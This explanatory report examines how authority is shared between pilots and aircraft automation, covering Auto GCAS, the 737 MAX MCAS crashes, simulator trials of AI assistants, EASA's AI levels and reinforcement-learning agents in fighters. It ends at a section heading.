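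A pilot who has passed out cannot change the authorisation level, so the system has to change it if nobody else is at the controls. *Army successfully tests in-flight life-saving system for incapacitated pilots* (Mack, 2025) describes a Black Hawk helicopter with a system that monitors the pilot's vital signs. If the pilot loses consciousness, the system flies the aircraft back and can have a medical crew waiting.

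Between these extremes, the choice involves a trade-off. Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues compared the two kinds of automation in a 2012 Air Force Research Laboratory experiment, in which people supervised several simulated uncrewed vehicles and analysed images. Either the participants set the level of automation, or the system set it according to their performance. Participants who set the level themselves had a higher workload, but they were better at noticing changes and more confident in their decisions. Setting the level may have kept them more involved in the task, but this helps only people who can handle the extra work.

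Designers can also combine the two approaches, as PACT does with its pre-agreed rules. For displays, Miller and Dorneich suggest that the system could ask before making a change, announce it in advance or report it afterwards, and that the user should be able to return quickly to the previous display. A wrong inference then does fairly little harm, because the user can undo an unwanted map zoom. Flares cannot be recovered once released, so a system needs better grounds for changing its authority over them than for changing a map.

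### The dispute over levels

Many researchers doubt that levels are a good way to describe how people and machines share work. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop using levels of autonomy to guide design. The board thought levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with people. It wanted designers instead to state which functions and responsibilities belonged to the human and which to the computer, and to allow for differences between mission phases and between the people involved.

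In the reconnaissance example, suppose the system may choose the path freely, must ask before using the second aircraft and may only recommend where to take extra pictures. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale these might be levels 7, 5 and 4. Their average is a little over 5, so a pilot who relied on it would expect the system to ask before everything it does, when in fact it can turn the aircraft without asking.

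Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues went further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), calling it a myth that levels of autonomy provide a sound scientific basis for planning such systems. A scale that divides tasks between people and machines leaves out how they depend on each other while they work. Some of the same researchers proposed that designers ask what each party needs to observe, predict and direct. For example, if the pilot may have to turn the helicopter towards the road, the display must show where the uncrewed aircraft will go next, a requirement that no authorisation level includes.

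Miller's reply, made before the Defense Science Board's report, was to keep levels but make them more specific. His 2005 paper treats delegation as a combination of a task, the resources for it and the authority over each. A system might use a unit's own aircraft freely but have to ask before using one that belongs to a larger formation. He defines seven degrees of authority:

| Authority | What the system may do |
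|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act without reporting |
| Inform | Decide and act, then report |
| Override | Decide and act unless the human steps in |
| Approval | Plan, then act once the human approves |
| Recommend | Propose a plan; the human decides, and chooses who carries it out |
| Monitor | Comment on the human's plan |
| None | Nothing |

Each part of a play can have a different degree of delegation. Policy can also set a maximum, so that any task involving the release of weapons needs a human's approval. Varying the degree by part answers the objection to a single number but, like PACT, leaves the pilot with many settings to remember. Sensible defaults therefore matter more than the freedom to choose.

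Others defend levels as useful for prediction. Mica Endsley argued in 2018 that the level of automation remains a central design decision because it affects how well people understand and supervise a system. In a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found that with more automation, people generally performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but had poorer situation awareness and coped worse when it failed. The harm was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

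Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning dispute how far these results apply outside the laboratory. In 2020 they reported finding no such trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. If experienced crews in complex workplaces do not follow the pattern, a level predicts less about them than the laboratory results suggest.

The criticisms are most damaging to schemes that set a single level for the whole aircraft. When each task has its own level, as in PACT, the pilot can still tell from the level whether the system will act if the pilot says nothing. The pilot also needs to know how long there is to object and what the system will do next, and designers have to provide that information separately.

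## Systems that take control unasked: ground collision avoidance and MCAS

Two systems already in service move the aircraft without asking the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, pulls a fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, lowers the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX airliner when the nose seems too high. Both follow fixed rules rather than learning from data. Both would sit near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because they act before the pilot can approve or veto anything. Auto GCAS has saved pilots' lives, while MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Several design choices other than the level of automation explain the difference.

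### How Auto GCAS decides to act

The US Air Force first tried to prevent ground collisions with warnings. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that a quarter of the fighters the Air Force had lost over forty years were working aircraft that flew into the ground. Pilots missed the warnings when they were busy, disoriented or unconscious, and extra training did not help. The warnings also had to come early enough for a pilot to react, so they often sounded when nothing was wrong, and pilots learned to ignore them.

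An invented example shows why. An aircraft dives at 45 degrees and 450 knots, or about 232 metres a second. If it pulls out at a steady speed and a steady 5 g, then

height lost = (*v*² ÷ *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *θ*) ÷ (*n* − 1)]

where *v* is the speed, *g* is 9.81, *n* is 5 and *θ* is the dive angle. The result is about 390 metres. The aircraft also falls 164 metres each second, so if it needs one second to roll upright, it must start to recover at about 550 metres. A warning that allows the pilot three more seconds to react must sound at about 1,040 metres. A pilot who means to pull out at 700 metres would therefore hear a needless warning on every such dive, whereas an automatic system could stay silent.

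Auto GCAS repeats a more detailed calculation throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g.
2. It uses the aircraft's satellite position to find the surrounding ground on a digital map. It usually scans a fan-shaped area ahead, which bends into a turn, and it keeps the highest point in each strip across the flight path.
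3. It compares the predicted path with this profile of the ground.
4. If the two touch anywhere, it flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

The system therefore tests the escape route rather than the current flight path, so a fighter can fly straight at a hillside without triggering it as long as the recovery would still clear the top. According to Griffin and colleagues, the pilot can no longer avoid the collision by the time the system acts. That claim is slightly too strong, because an F-16 can pull more than 5 g and the pilot may be planning a tighter manoeuvre than the software assumes. But few pilots would still want to decide differently at that point.

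### Why pilots accepted it

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of importance: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If two of them conflict, the more important one takes priority, so the system does not intervene when there is reason to doubt its data.

Collision avoidance comes last because unnecessary interventions can also endanger pilots. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version, explains that pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, and that a needless pull-up can disorient them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the team behind the operational version decided early that it had to be "nuisance free". Engineers used pilot-triggered recoveries to work out what pilots would consider a nuisance, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System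 design, integration, & flight test*.

Pilots also had years to try the system. Skoog reports in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* that over forty evaluation pilots experienced more than 2,500 automatic recoveries during 22 years of work on one test F-16. The technology saved that aircraft from a crash in 1995. For later tests, Skoog's team measured safety by how many seconds the aircraft could delay the recovery before it was too late. They planned to start with a margin of at least four seconds and work down to one and a half, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable.

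The pilot can still select the system's mode, override a recovery, or start one if disoriented but conscious. These controls address part of the objection that had made it hard to win support for the British "Safety Net" proposal.

On 14 May 2020 Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, said the ground collision avoidance system had saved ten pilots and nine F-16s, in an announcement reproduced by Defence Blog. One of those pilots was a student who lost consciousness during training in 2016. He and his instructor later visited the NASA engineers who helped develop the system, and both said that one of them would be dead without it, according to Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*. The FAA VAIL project reports no F-16 crashes of this kind in more than eight years of service. For the F-35, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives an official estimate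 of more than 26 collisions prevented over the fleet's life.

Other forces are now adopting such systems. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting its Super Hornets and Growlers with the system. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a similar system on its F-16s.

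A count of rescues leaves out any needless recoveries, and Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, argue that researchers have still not paid enough attention to avoiding them. The system has other limits too:

- It knows the ground only from its map, so it cannot avoid a mast that the map leaves out.
- It may be inactive when the pilot needs it, because it switches itself off if its data look wrong.
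- In flight tests it could prevent every past type of F-16 ground collision with the landing gear up, a result that does not cover landings.
- Its single manoeuvre suits powerful fighters. Slower aircraft climb less well, so their version has to choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

### How one sensor brought down a Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter to pull than regulations allow. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It was active only when the pilot was flying manually with the flaps up. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's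 transport safety committee, MCAS also made the aircraft handle so much like its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training to switch.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS first pushed the nose down as soon as the crew retracted the flaps, and it did so more than twenty times in the last six and a half minutes of the flight.

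The captain could stop each movement by using the trim switches on his control column to move the stabiliser himself. But using them reset MCAS, which could start again five seconds after he let go because the faulty sensor still gave a high reading. MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than the captain could. In one exchange, it lowered the trim by about 1.5 units in six seconds, and he needed about eight seconds to restore it.

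Each new command started from wherever the stabiliser was, so small shortfalls added up. At low speed, MCAS could move it by 2.5 degrees at a time, and it had only 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel. Suppose that a pilot reverses 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time:

| Activation | After MCAS acts | After the pilot trims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5° nose-down | 1.0° |
| 2 | 3.5° | 2.0° |
| 3 | 4.2° (the physical limit) | 2.7° |

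The captain avoided this for more than five minutes by reversing almost all of the trim. He then gave control to the first officer without telling him how much trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed in shorter bursts, and the setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 in less than a minute. By the end he was pulling with over 100 pounds of force and still could not raise the nose. Regulations allow no more than 75 pounds, even for a short time. All 189 people on board died.

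### What the crews knew

The Lion Air pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, and their training did not cover it. Boeing had proposed leaving it out in 2016, and the FAA had agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal flight, and that existing procedures would deal with a fault.

KNKT identifies three ways in which a crew could have kept control:

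- They could stop using the trim switches, so that MCAS did not reset.
- They could hold the switches long enough each time to undo the whole movement.
- They could turn off electric trim with two cutout switches and turn the trim wheel by hand.

A pilot who did not know how MCAS worked would probably not choose the first option, because it means leaving the nose-down trim alone. The cutout switches were part of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which moves continuously, but under MCAS the stabiliser kept stopping and starting. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled this feature while MCAS was active because MCAS had to work against a pilot's pull. A false stall warning was shaking the captain's column throughout, and the alert for disagreeing sensors did not work because the airline had not bought an optional display.

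Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds and then trim fully. The captain pulled back on the column in under two seconds, but took ten seconds to use the trim switches the first time and eight the second. Boeing had tested a false activation in a simulator only at the high-speed limit of 0.6 degrees. It never simulated a faulty sensor or repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots considered repeated activations no worse than a single one.

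The crew of the same aircraft's previous flight had the same fault and landed safely. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to decide to use the cutout switches, and MCAS activated 12 times before they did. The FAA (2020) had concluded from that flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could handle the failure. This evidence was weak because it came from only one crew, who also had an extra pilot in the cockpit to help.

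After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond. Four months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 lost a sensor vane. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, said a bird had probably knocked it off. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how MCAS activated four times and became impossible for the crew to oppose. All 157 people on board died.

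Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. Ethiopia's report names repeated MCAS commands, triggered by a faulty sensor, as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 MAX* (2022) reports that the chief investigator blamed Boeing for not disclosing the problems early enough. The NTSB replied that airlines already had the information and that the report neglected the crew's performance, according to AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022). Even if the NTSB is right on both points, the second crash shows that telling pilots about a dangerous system is not enough to make it safe. The crew still had to recognise the fault and complete the right procedure while the aircraft became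 harder to fly.

### What the redesign changed

The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and approved its return in November 2020. It now required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Boeing therefore changed the software so that:

- MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
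- It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and using the trim switches no longer resets it.
- It stops before the stabiliser reaches a position that the pilot could not counter with the column alone.
- A separate monitor detects and shuts down false trim commands from the flight control computers.

Boeing also made the sensor alert work on every aircraft and revised or added eight emergency procedures. US airline pilots had to complete special training before flying the aircraft.

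When its two sensors disagree, MCAS cannot determine which one is wrong, so it has to switch itself off. Auto GCAS also switches itself off when its data may be unreliable. With MCAS off, the pilot loses the extra column force near a stall, which is a small loss compared with a false command. Boeing's *737 Updates* states that pilots can still override MCAS at any time.

| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
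|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Pilots can select its mode | Missing from pilots' manuals | Covered in procedures and training |
| Training | Pilots can start a recovery themselves | None | Required before flying the aircraft |
| Sensors | Satellite position and a map, with monitors that block it if data look wrong | One | Two, which must agree |
| Repeated action | Needs another predicted collision | Possible five seconds after the pilot trims | Once per high-angle event |
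| Override | Pilot can override the recovery | Trim switches, which reset it, or cutout switches | Trim switches, cutout switches or the column |

The redesign's most important changes are probably the second sensor and the limits on movement, because they protect a crew who have not worked out what is happening. Disclosure and a simple override matter most for failures the designers did not foresee. Designers should require both from the start, since pilots can't use an override properly if they don't know what they are overriding.

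### Should the pilot always be in charge?

Sheridan, in *Human-Automation Interaction in Single Pilot Carrier Operation*, argues that humans should not be in charge when they are inattentive, have no time to respond, or lack the knowledge to manage the situation. He adds that human response times have a long tail, with a few far longer than most. For example, if half of all responses took less than three seconds, a distribution of the shape he describes could put 23 per cent above five seconds and 4 per cent above ten. A system designed around the typical response time would fail pilots who respond this slowly.

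Auto GCAS supports his first two conditions. An unconscious pilot can't make a decision, and a disoriented one may not make it in time. The system calculates only whether the aircraft can still avoid the ground, so it doesn't have to judge whether the pilot is attentive, which the British Cognition Monitor tried to do.

Sheridan's conditions describe the state of the human, but MCAS shows that there must also be good grounds for the machine to act. The Lion Air captain was attentive and was right to hold the nose up, while MCAS was acting on a false reading. He was short of time largely because MCAS kept activating, and he lacked knowledge of the system only because Boeing had left it out of his manual. A designer who withholds information from pilots cannot reasonably use their ignorance to justify overruling them.

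The usual reply from the pilots' side is that "the captain is still the captain", as a FlightGlobal editorial puts it. The editorial distinguishes between functional authority, which a captain can delegate to a computer, and executive responsibility, which the captain keeps. It says pilots readily correct a first officer's mistakes but hesitate to correct a computer's, and it blames their training. The reply works well for MCAS, since the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight saved it by switching off the electric trim. Test programmes rely on the same safeguard when they put safety pilots aboard fighters flown by AI. But the editorial also expects captains to understand what their subordinates are doing, and nobody had told the Lion Air captain that MCAS existed.

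An override doesn't help an unconscious pilot, and it may not help a disoriented one, who could use it to cancel a correct recovery. But removing it to protect the disoriented pilot would also take it away from a pilot who has noticed that the map or the sensors are wrong. Auto GCAS keeps the override, even though a pilot may occasionally misuse it. That seems the better choice as long as needless recoveries remain possible, because a pilot who can't stop one may hit something missing from the system's data.

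## Simulator trials of AI assistants in patrol and transport aircraft

Auto GCAS and MCAS each make one kind of movement when a fixed condition occurs. Researchers have recently used simulators and desktop computers to test assistants with wider duties, such as flying a whole patrol or working through an engine checklist. They varied how much the assistants could do without approval. Most of the trials were small.

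### An automated pilot that avoids danger unprompted

In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024), 28 people patrolled a coastline in a simulator while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. The participants, whose average age was 23, acted as intelligence analysts rather than pilots. They had to find armed enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels, which meant getting close enough to identify each ship while staying out of range of its weapons.

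In Waypoint mode the automated pilot followed a set search pattern, and the participant had to redirect it around enemy ships. In Collision Avoidance mode it steered around them by itself, though the participant could still choose where to go next. Participants tried both modes under a light task load and a heavy one, which had more and faster ships.

The avoidance software used control barrier functions, which limit how fast the aircraft may approach a danger zone. In a simple version, with *h* as the distance to the edge of the zone and *k* as a constant the designer chooses,

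closing speed ≤ *k* × *h*

If *k* is 0.02 per second (an invented value), the aircraft may approach at up to 200 metres a second from 10 kilometres away, up to 100 from 5 kilometres, and not at all at the edge. An aircraft flying straight at the zone at 100 metres a second must start to turn 5 kilometres out. The software picks the command closest to what the aircraft would otherwise have done, from those that obey the limit for every ship.

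With few ships, the aircraft took almost no damage in either mode. With many, Collision Avoidance kept damage low while Waypoint did not, but missions took longer. To compare the two, Agbeyibor and colleagues gave damage and time equal weight:

score = 1 − ½ × (damage ÷ worst damage + time ÷ longest time)

Collision Avoidance came out ahead on this score, but other weights could reverse the result. Suppose a cautious run has 10 per cent of the worst damage and 90 per cent of the longest time, while a fast run has 50 and 60 per cent. If damage and time count equally, the cautious run scores higher, at 0.50 to 0.45. If time counts twice as much as damage, the fast run scores higher, at 0.43 to 0.37. The experimenters chose the weights, which express a priority like those in the Pilot's Associate.

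Sometimes no safe command existed, because danger zones overlapped or ships closed in from several sides. The software then failed without warning, and the aircraft flew into a danger zone unless the participant rerouted it by hand. At least five of the roughly 28 Collision Avoidance runs with many ships had unusually high damage for this reason. Agbeyibor and colleagues call this over-reliance. They also found Collision Avoidance more predictable, because with many ships the middle half of its scores spanned 0.057, compared with 0.163 for Waypoint. But that measure ignores the best and worst quarters of the runs, so it can leave out the most important failures.

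Participants may also have understood the situation less well in Collision Avoidance mode. With many ships, 44.4 per cent answered a question about it correctly, compared with 70.3 per cent in Waypoint mode. However, each condition had only one question, and the questions differed. In Waypoint mode, participants had to say how many red targets had appeared, give or take one, while in Collision Avoidance mode they had to name the emptiest quarter of the search area, which may be harder. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control station as much in one mode as in the other.

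*Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, by the same team, describes two more modes and reports how 27 participants reacted to all four. Participants were neutral about a mode that suggested search patterns on request and disliked one that could refuse their waypoints without explanation. They clearly preferred Collision Avoidance because it helped them while leaving them full authority over the route, though that authority was of little use to anyone who did not notice that the help had stopped.

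The team next planned to build an automated pilot that would change its speed and flying style based on sensor measurements of the person's engagement. It would limit the harm from poor awareness instead of trying to restore it. Later trials by other groups have used professional pilots.

### An assistant that runs the engine checklist

Saunders, Blundell and colleagues at Cranfield University and Rolls-Royce (2026), in *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, tested an assistant that announced its steps as it worked through the engine shutdown checklist. They asked four professional pilots to deal alone with high engine oil temperature during cruise, after the other pilot had become incapacitated. Two pilots flew six scenarios each and two flew eight. In half of the scenarios the pilot was in the seat, and in the other half was away from it and had to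 work out afterwards what the assistant had done.

The display showed a countdown before each step, usually of 5 to 10 seconds, during which the pilot could veto the step. The researchers also varied how the assistant reported its progress, using coloured text, spoken narration or throttle levers that moved by themselves.

The pilots objected most to the narration. They feared it would mask radio calls from air traffic control. They wanted speech only for major events and a chime for the rest. One liked the calm voice but wanted to be able to silence it. Another complained that it read out the checklist when he needed to know what the assistant was doing. Even so, Saunders and colleagues judged from the interviews that narration had helped the pilots keep track.

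The countdown also caused problems, although the pilots had supplied the timings. One found that the checklist moved on before he could check each step, while another pointed out that longer delays would only draw the pilot into watching the timer. The timer also appeared on steps that the pilot had to perform. One pilot saw it run out, wondered why nothing had happened, and then realised that he had to perform the step. Veto and consent looked alike on the display, so he could not tell what would happen if he did not respond.

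The assistant also fitted badly with normal procedures. In a two-pilot crew, one flies while the other runs the checklist, and both confirm a critical switch before either moves it. The assistant took over the checklist but did not take over the confirmation. It started dealing with the faulty engine straight away. The aircraft could not hold its height on one engine, so the pilots would rather have set maximum continuous thrust on the good engine, begun a descent and told air traffic control. One pilot said he might have used his command authority to leave the faulty engine running.

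In principle he could have done so, but intervening switched the whole assistant off and left him with a half-finished checklist. PACT would suit this case better because it sets a separate level for each task. The assistant would need the pilot's consent for the fuel switch, and the pilot could veto the less critical steps. The pilots suggested a button to start the assistant when they were ready. *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management* examines a similar idea, in which the system performs a series of actions after the pilot activates it. A start button would let the pilot descend first, but it would not replace the second person who checks the switch.

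### An offer to take over

In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) used their STAR-SKY testbed to simulate a Rafale strike mission with refuelling, restricted airspace and missile threats. Participants flew without help, with a simple autopilot that they could switch on, or with an AI that recommended taking over control of height and heading. The AI took over only if the participant accepted its recommendation.

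| Average result | No help | Autopilot | AI offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Practice could explain part of this improvement, because the mission stayed much the same and everyone flew the conditions in the same order (no help, autopilot, AI offer) twice. The flights without help were therefore the first and fourth, and those with the AI were the third and sixth. Paul and colleagues present the results as a pilot study and give neither the number of participants nor a test of statistical significance. They also don't report how often people accepted the offer, so it is unclear whether the pilots used their right to refuse.

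### Consent against forced handovers

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on consent. The study tested 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. At a desktop computer, each aviator had to simultaneously watch warning lights, answer radio instructions, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel. Software estimated the workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate was too high, the software picked a task to automate, and when it was too low, the software picked one to return to the aviator.

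In two of the four ten-minute sessions, the software suggested each change and the pilot decided. In the other two it made the changes itself and the pilot could not reverse them. A panel explaining the workload estimate and its limits was visible in one session of each kind. The averages were:

| Measure | Consent, panel hidden | Consent, panel visible | Forced, panel hidden | Forced, panel visible |
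|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the current state (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Gaze on the automated fuel task | 12% | 14% | 18% | 33% |
| Rated workload (out of 100) | 62 | 60 | 61 | 62 |
| Rated trust in performance (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

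Pilots understood the situation much better when they approved the changes, though they noticed slightly less about its current state. The test of understanding may have favoured approval, because one question was about which tasks the software had recently automated, and a pilot who has just approved a change is likely to remember it.

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that consent increased trust, based mainly on the finding that pilots spent less time watching automated tasks. The pilots' own ratings of trust hardly changed. Less monitoring is a good sign only if the automation is reliable, and it scored only about 80 per cent on the fuel task, so a pilot who stopped watching it might have trusted it too much.

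Their advice to hide the panel by default is less well supported. They report that hiding it reduced workload and improved prediction, but their averages show better prediction with the panel visible and almost equal workload ratings throughout. In the forced condition, pilots had less authority than at PACT's top level, where they can interrupt. The trial therefore compared requiring pilots' consent with giving them no say, and did not test a veto.

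### How far such small trials go

Four pilots are enough to find common faults in a design. If a fault would trouble a share *p* of all pilots, the chance that at least one of *n* participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Four participants have a 94 per cent chance of revealing a fault that troubles half of all pilots, but only a 34 per cent chance of revealing one that troubles a tenth. The confusing timer at Cranfield is therefore a real problem even though only one pilot reported it, but the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that there is no fault. Four interviews also cannot show how many pilots would reject narration. Even 28 participants have only a 25 per cent chance of revealing a fault that affects one person in a hundred, and aviation safety depends on finding faults at least that rare.

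Although its participants were not pilots, the patrol experiment is fairly good evidence that people miss a silent failure when they are busy with something else, since it tested an analyst's job. It cannot show how often a trained crew would miss the same failure, because pilots might recover sooner or have more to do. Vogl and colleagues' aviators had the relevant experience, but their desktop tasks lacked the motion and danger of flight.

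### EASA's levels and the rules in 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by what is left for the human to do. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA divides applications as follows:

| Level | The AI's role | The human's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the human can perceive or analyse | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the human to choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
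| 2A | Cooperates with the human, and may decide and act | Oversees, and can override at any time |
| 2B | Collaborates with the human, and may decide and act | Oversees, and can override at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

Level 0 covers AI that processes information without any link to decisions. The human remains accountable at Levels 1 and 2. EASA expects to have to reconsider who is accountable at Level 3, because the system holds the authority at that level.

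EASA has not classified the assistants in these trials, but its definitions suggest the following places:

| Assistant | What it could do | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol pilot, Waypoint or Collision Avoidance | Fly the aircraft, while the person could redirect it | 2 |
| Patrol pilot that could refuse waypoints | Fly the aircraft and overrule the person | 3A |
| Cranfield assistant, pilot in the seat | Perform checklist steps unless interrupted | 2 |
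| Cranfield assistant, pilot away | Perform checklist steps with nobody watching | 3B |
| STAR-SKY offer | Take over height and heading once the pilot accepted | 2 |
| Army automation with consent | Take over a task once the pilot approved | 2 |
| Army automation without consent | Take and return tasks, with no override | 3A |

The Cranfield assistant moves from Level 2 to Level 3 when the pilot leaves the seat, although its software stays the same. The Army's forced version does not fit any level well, because its pilots could watch the automation but not act as a safeguard. Several of these prototypes followed scripts or fixed thresholds and were not trained on data, so the levels describe the roles they played in the trials, not the AI a manufacturer would have to certify.

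Level 2 is also very broad. It covers both systems that wait for consent and systems that act unless stopped, as long as the human can override them, so a pilot can't tell from the level alone whether an assistant will act if nobody responds.

EASA's AI rules were unfinished in 2026. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal sets general standards for AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal would apply the standards to each area of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that it was due in 2026.

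In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Comments were due by 12 August. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would at first accept machine learning only in components below the two highest assurance levels, which excludes the functions where an error could do the most harm.

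### A subordinate that knows its limits

A right to override protects the flight only if the pilot notices that something is wrong. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, told a conference in 2026 that aviation relies far too heavily on pilots noticing. She argued that pilots can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility, meaning accountability, for a safe outcome (Aerospace America, 2026). Yet designers let the automation act freely and leave the pilot to watch for rare failures. People do this badly, a finding she traced to a 1951 National Research Council report.

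Pritchett, quoted by Brinkmann, proposes an "autonomous subordinate" as an alternative. A manager can give a good subordinate a job without constant supervision, because good subordinates "know their limits and when to call for help". Pritchett wants automation to explain its plans in terms a busy pilot can use, as one pilot might tell another that he will slow down if they hit turbulence. She would happily let automation tune the radios and run routine system checks, and keep more of the flying for pilots.

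*Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025) offers some support for keeping pilots busy. Pilots reacted faster with the automatic thrust control switched off than in fully automated flight, and their brain activity suggested that they were more alert. Their workload did not rise significantly.

The patrol experiment shows why it matters that software can signal for help. The avoidance software could detect when it had found no safe command, so the designers could have added an alarm with little effort. Other limits are harder to detect. The original MCAS could not detect that its only sensor was wrong, so it could not have raised an alarm when one was most needed. EASA (2026) likewise told aviation authorities in September that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asked them to check whether the human's expected role is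 realistic.

The software must also alert the analyst early enough to respond. If the patrol software fails when the aircraft is 1 kilometre from a danger zone and flying at 100 metres a second, the analyst has ten seconds to turn from monitoring ships, understand the problem and choose a new route. An alarm that sounded when the gaps between zones began to close would allow more time, but it would also sound when the software was going to resolve the problem itself. Designers of ground-collision warnings faced the same choice, and pilots learned to ignore the alarms.

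## AI agents flying crewed fighters: the X-62A and the Gripen E

The assistants in the simulator trials mostly followed scripts or formulas. Agents that learned by practice have also flown real fighters with a pilot aboard. The two best-documented cases are the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, and the Gripen E, a single-seat fighter that the Swedish company Saab builds for operational use. In both, the pilot delegated the manoeuvring to a trained agent, so nobody could brief the pilot by reading out its rules.

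### How an agent learns to dogfight

The X-62A's first AI flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that aimed to increase pilots' trust in autonomous aircraft. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), ACE began with dogfights (close fights between aircraft in sight of each other) because human pilots must master dogfighting before they move on to harder missions, such as escorting other aircraft. DARPA first held a simulated contest with eight finalists. The entries ranged from hand-written rules to systems that learned the whole task.

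The entry described in that paper used reinforcement learning. The agent flies a simulated fight, receives rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total it can expect:

total = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Each *r* is the reward at one step, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The team trained several policies, each choosing the agent's actions in one kind of situation, and the agent switched between them during the fight. Training followed a curriculum, moving from easy problems to harder ones.

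The rewards determine how the agent balances winning against the risk of losing, as a pilot's priorities do in a planning system. Suppose a win earns 1 point, a loss loses *c* points and any other outcome, including breaking off the fight, earns nothing. If the agent has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of losing, an attack's expected score is 0.5 − 0.2*c*. The agent should therefore learn to attack if *c* is 2 and to break off if *c* is 3. A pilot can change priorities before take-off, but engineers fix this balance during training unless they make it an input that the pilot can set.

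### Limits between the agent and the aircraft

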